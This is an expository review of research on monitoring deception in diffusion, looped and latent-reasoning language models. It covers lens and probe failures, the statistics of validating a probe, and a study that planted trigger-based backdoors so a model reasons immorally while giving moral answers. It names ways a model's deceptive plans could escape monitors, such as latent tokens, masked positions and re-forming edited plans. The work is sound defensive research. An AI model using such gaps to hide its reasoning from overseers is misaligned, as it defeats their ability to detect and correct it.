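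Diffusion language models may be easier to monitor in one respect. A standard one carries only the partly finished text from one pass to the next and recomputes its activations each time. A plan can therefore last only if it can be recovered from the prompt and the words already in place, so a monitor would have many chances to catch it. But the model can settle on a misleading conclusion while the end of its answer is still masked. A probe trained on finished text might not recognize the plan at the masked positions, and an autoencoder trained only on visible words might not represent it well. Wang, Jiang and colleagues didn't test either possibility because their experiments did not involve deception.

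### Loops and silent failures

Ouro, a looped model, runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn repeats a core of only four layers, and the number of repetitions can vary. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) adapted the lens that Murphy and Brostow had used to compare concepts. They first had to work around standard software, which stores only one set of activations per layer. In a looped model, each repetition overwrites the last without an error message, so only the final repetition's activations remain. Wang and Reid solved this by treating every repetition of a layer as a separate layer.

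Wang and Reid still got a misleading result when they aimed a lens at Ouro's final output, because it showed only punctuation in the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onwards. For a prompt that mentioned the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the concept "Italy" was present in both the second and third loops, but a linear map from one to the other lost it. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of each loop to be readable as a prediction, and Wang and Reid think the next loop then re-encodes that prediction in its own way. In Huginn, a lens worked over about two repetitions.

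Interventions have similar limits. Ouro tends to reconstruct the original content in each loop, so researchers have to repeat an edit in every remaining loop. If they suppressed a deceptive plan in only one loop, the model might form it again, and they could wrongly conclude that what they edited was irrelevant.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight looped models. Some, including Ouro, receive the prompt only once, while others, including Huginn, receive it again on every repetition. Models that received it again tolerated random noise fifty times the size of their starting state, while the others produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times the size of theirs. A model that recovers this well from noise might also undo a researcher's edit, especially one made early on.

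Attention analysis fared better, because attention heads kept the same roles from one repetition to the next. In six of the eight models, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer were already settled after the first repetition. A monitor that checked only the last repetition would therefore usually get the right token but could miss how the model arrived at it. Reading the repetitions in between can be difficult, though. According to *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), the readability of Huginn's intermediate states varies dramatically with the layer and the decoding method.

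### Reasoning in vectors

Latent reasoning models remove written reasoning, the easiest thing to monitor. Models such as Coconut and CODI feed the final layer's activations back in as the next input, without turning them into a word. These vectors, called latent tokens, could contain a deceptive plan that never appears as text.

Some of the reasoning in current latent reasoning models can be decoded. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) compared each latent token with the model's vocabulary. One problem asked how long Carmen spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. The subtotals, 30 and 40, and then the total, 70, appeared among the best matches. Where the models needed their latent tokens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover a complete expected solution for up to 65–93% of the problems that the models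 answered correctly.

But on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers when the researchers removed the latent tokens. The reasoning may have taken place while the models read the question. If so, a deception monitor that examined only the latent tokens would miss it. Such a monitor would also have no expected solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's method doesn't need one, because it checks whether the decoded steps change as they should when the question changes. It found a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which is discouraging for efforts to decode unexpected plans.

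Probes do not require anyone to decode the reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) asked whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint, such as a user's remark about what the answer might be. They ran each question with and without the hint and counted the model as relying on it if the hint changed its answer. They used small models based on Llama-3.2-1B that they had further trained to use hints.

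Probes on the answer were the best monitors overall, and on arithmetic they worked almost as well for latent reasoning as for written reasoning. They were less reliable on general questions. When Ferreira and colleagues switched to a new set of questions, the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.05, to 0.76, for the model that reasoned in words. It fell by 0.17, to 0.74, for one latent reasoning model and by 0.25, to 0.53, for the other, which is close to chance. A developer who tested that last probe only on the original questions would have missed this failure.

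### The cost of trusting a tool again

Getting a tool to run on a new architecture often takes fairly little time and compute. Wang and Reid fitted their lenses for Ouro in under three hours on at most three GPUs, although finding the silent failures took additional work. But a developer wants to know how often the tool will miss deception in the new model, and running it on ordinary conversations cannot measure that.

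Suppose d is the share of replies that are deceptive, s is the share of deceptive replies that a probe flags, and f is the share of honest replies that it flags by mistake. If the probe stays silent, the probability that the reply is deceptive is

d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)].

If 10% of replies are deceptive (d) and the probe flags 1% of honest replies (f), the value of a negative result depends on the share of deceptive replies the probe catches (s). If it catches 90%, a reply it doesn't flag has about a 1% chance of being deceptive. If it catches only 10% in the new architecture, that chance is about 9%. The developer can estimate f from replies that are almost certainly honest, which are plentiful, but estimating s requires replies from the new model that are known to be deceptive. A probe that has stopped working may even look better than before, because it raises fewer false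 alarms.

The number of examples doesn't need to be large. If a probe flags 29 out of 29 independent examples, its true detection rate is probably at least 90%, since a probe with a lower rate would flag all 29 less than 5% of the time. But the estimate applies only to the kind of deception in the examples.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a Coconut-style model about the size of the original GPT-2 with two trigger tokens. Training paired the "arming" trigger with immoral reasoning but a moral answer. When the "release" trigger was also present, the model's answers were usually immoral as well. Ramjee trained probes to detect arming when the release trigger was present, so armed and unarmed models behaved differently. Ramjee then tested the probes without the release trigger, when both gave moral answers more than 90% of the time.

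| Latent token that the probe reads | Accuracy when the answers differ | Accuracy when the answers look alike |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| Sixth | 88.7% | 58.3% |

The sixth-token probe was 89.4% accurate on visible misbehaviour but barely better than chance on hidden misbehaviour, so someone who validated it only on visible misbehaviour would overestimate how well it detects the hidden kind. Even the 89.4% may overstate how well it detects immoral reasoning. In both training and testing, the arming trigger was in the prompt of every armed example and no unarmed one, so the probes could have been detecting the trigger instead.

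The difficulty is in producing deception that resembles what a developer fears and labelling it without relying on the tool under test. Computing power was not the obstacle, since training the model took about eight GPU-hours. Researchers can train a model to err on cue, plant a trigger, or compare answers with and without a hint. These methods can be used on any architecture because their labels are based on behaviour, but none of them produces a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

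Converting an existing model might allow a fairer comparison. Developers made LoopUS, one of the models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, by turning an ordinary transformer, Qwen3-1.7B, into a looped model. They have also made hybrids by replacing some of a transformer's attention layers. Researchers could plant a deceptive behaviour in a transformer, convert the model, check that it still deceives in the same situations, and run the same tool on both versions. If the tool missed the deception only after the conversion, researchers could attribute the failure to the new design with much more confidence than if the two models also differed in their training data. But conversion involves further training, so researchers would also need to give a second copy of the transformer similar training without changing its design.
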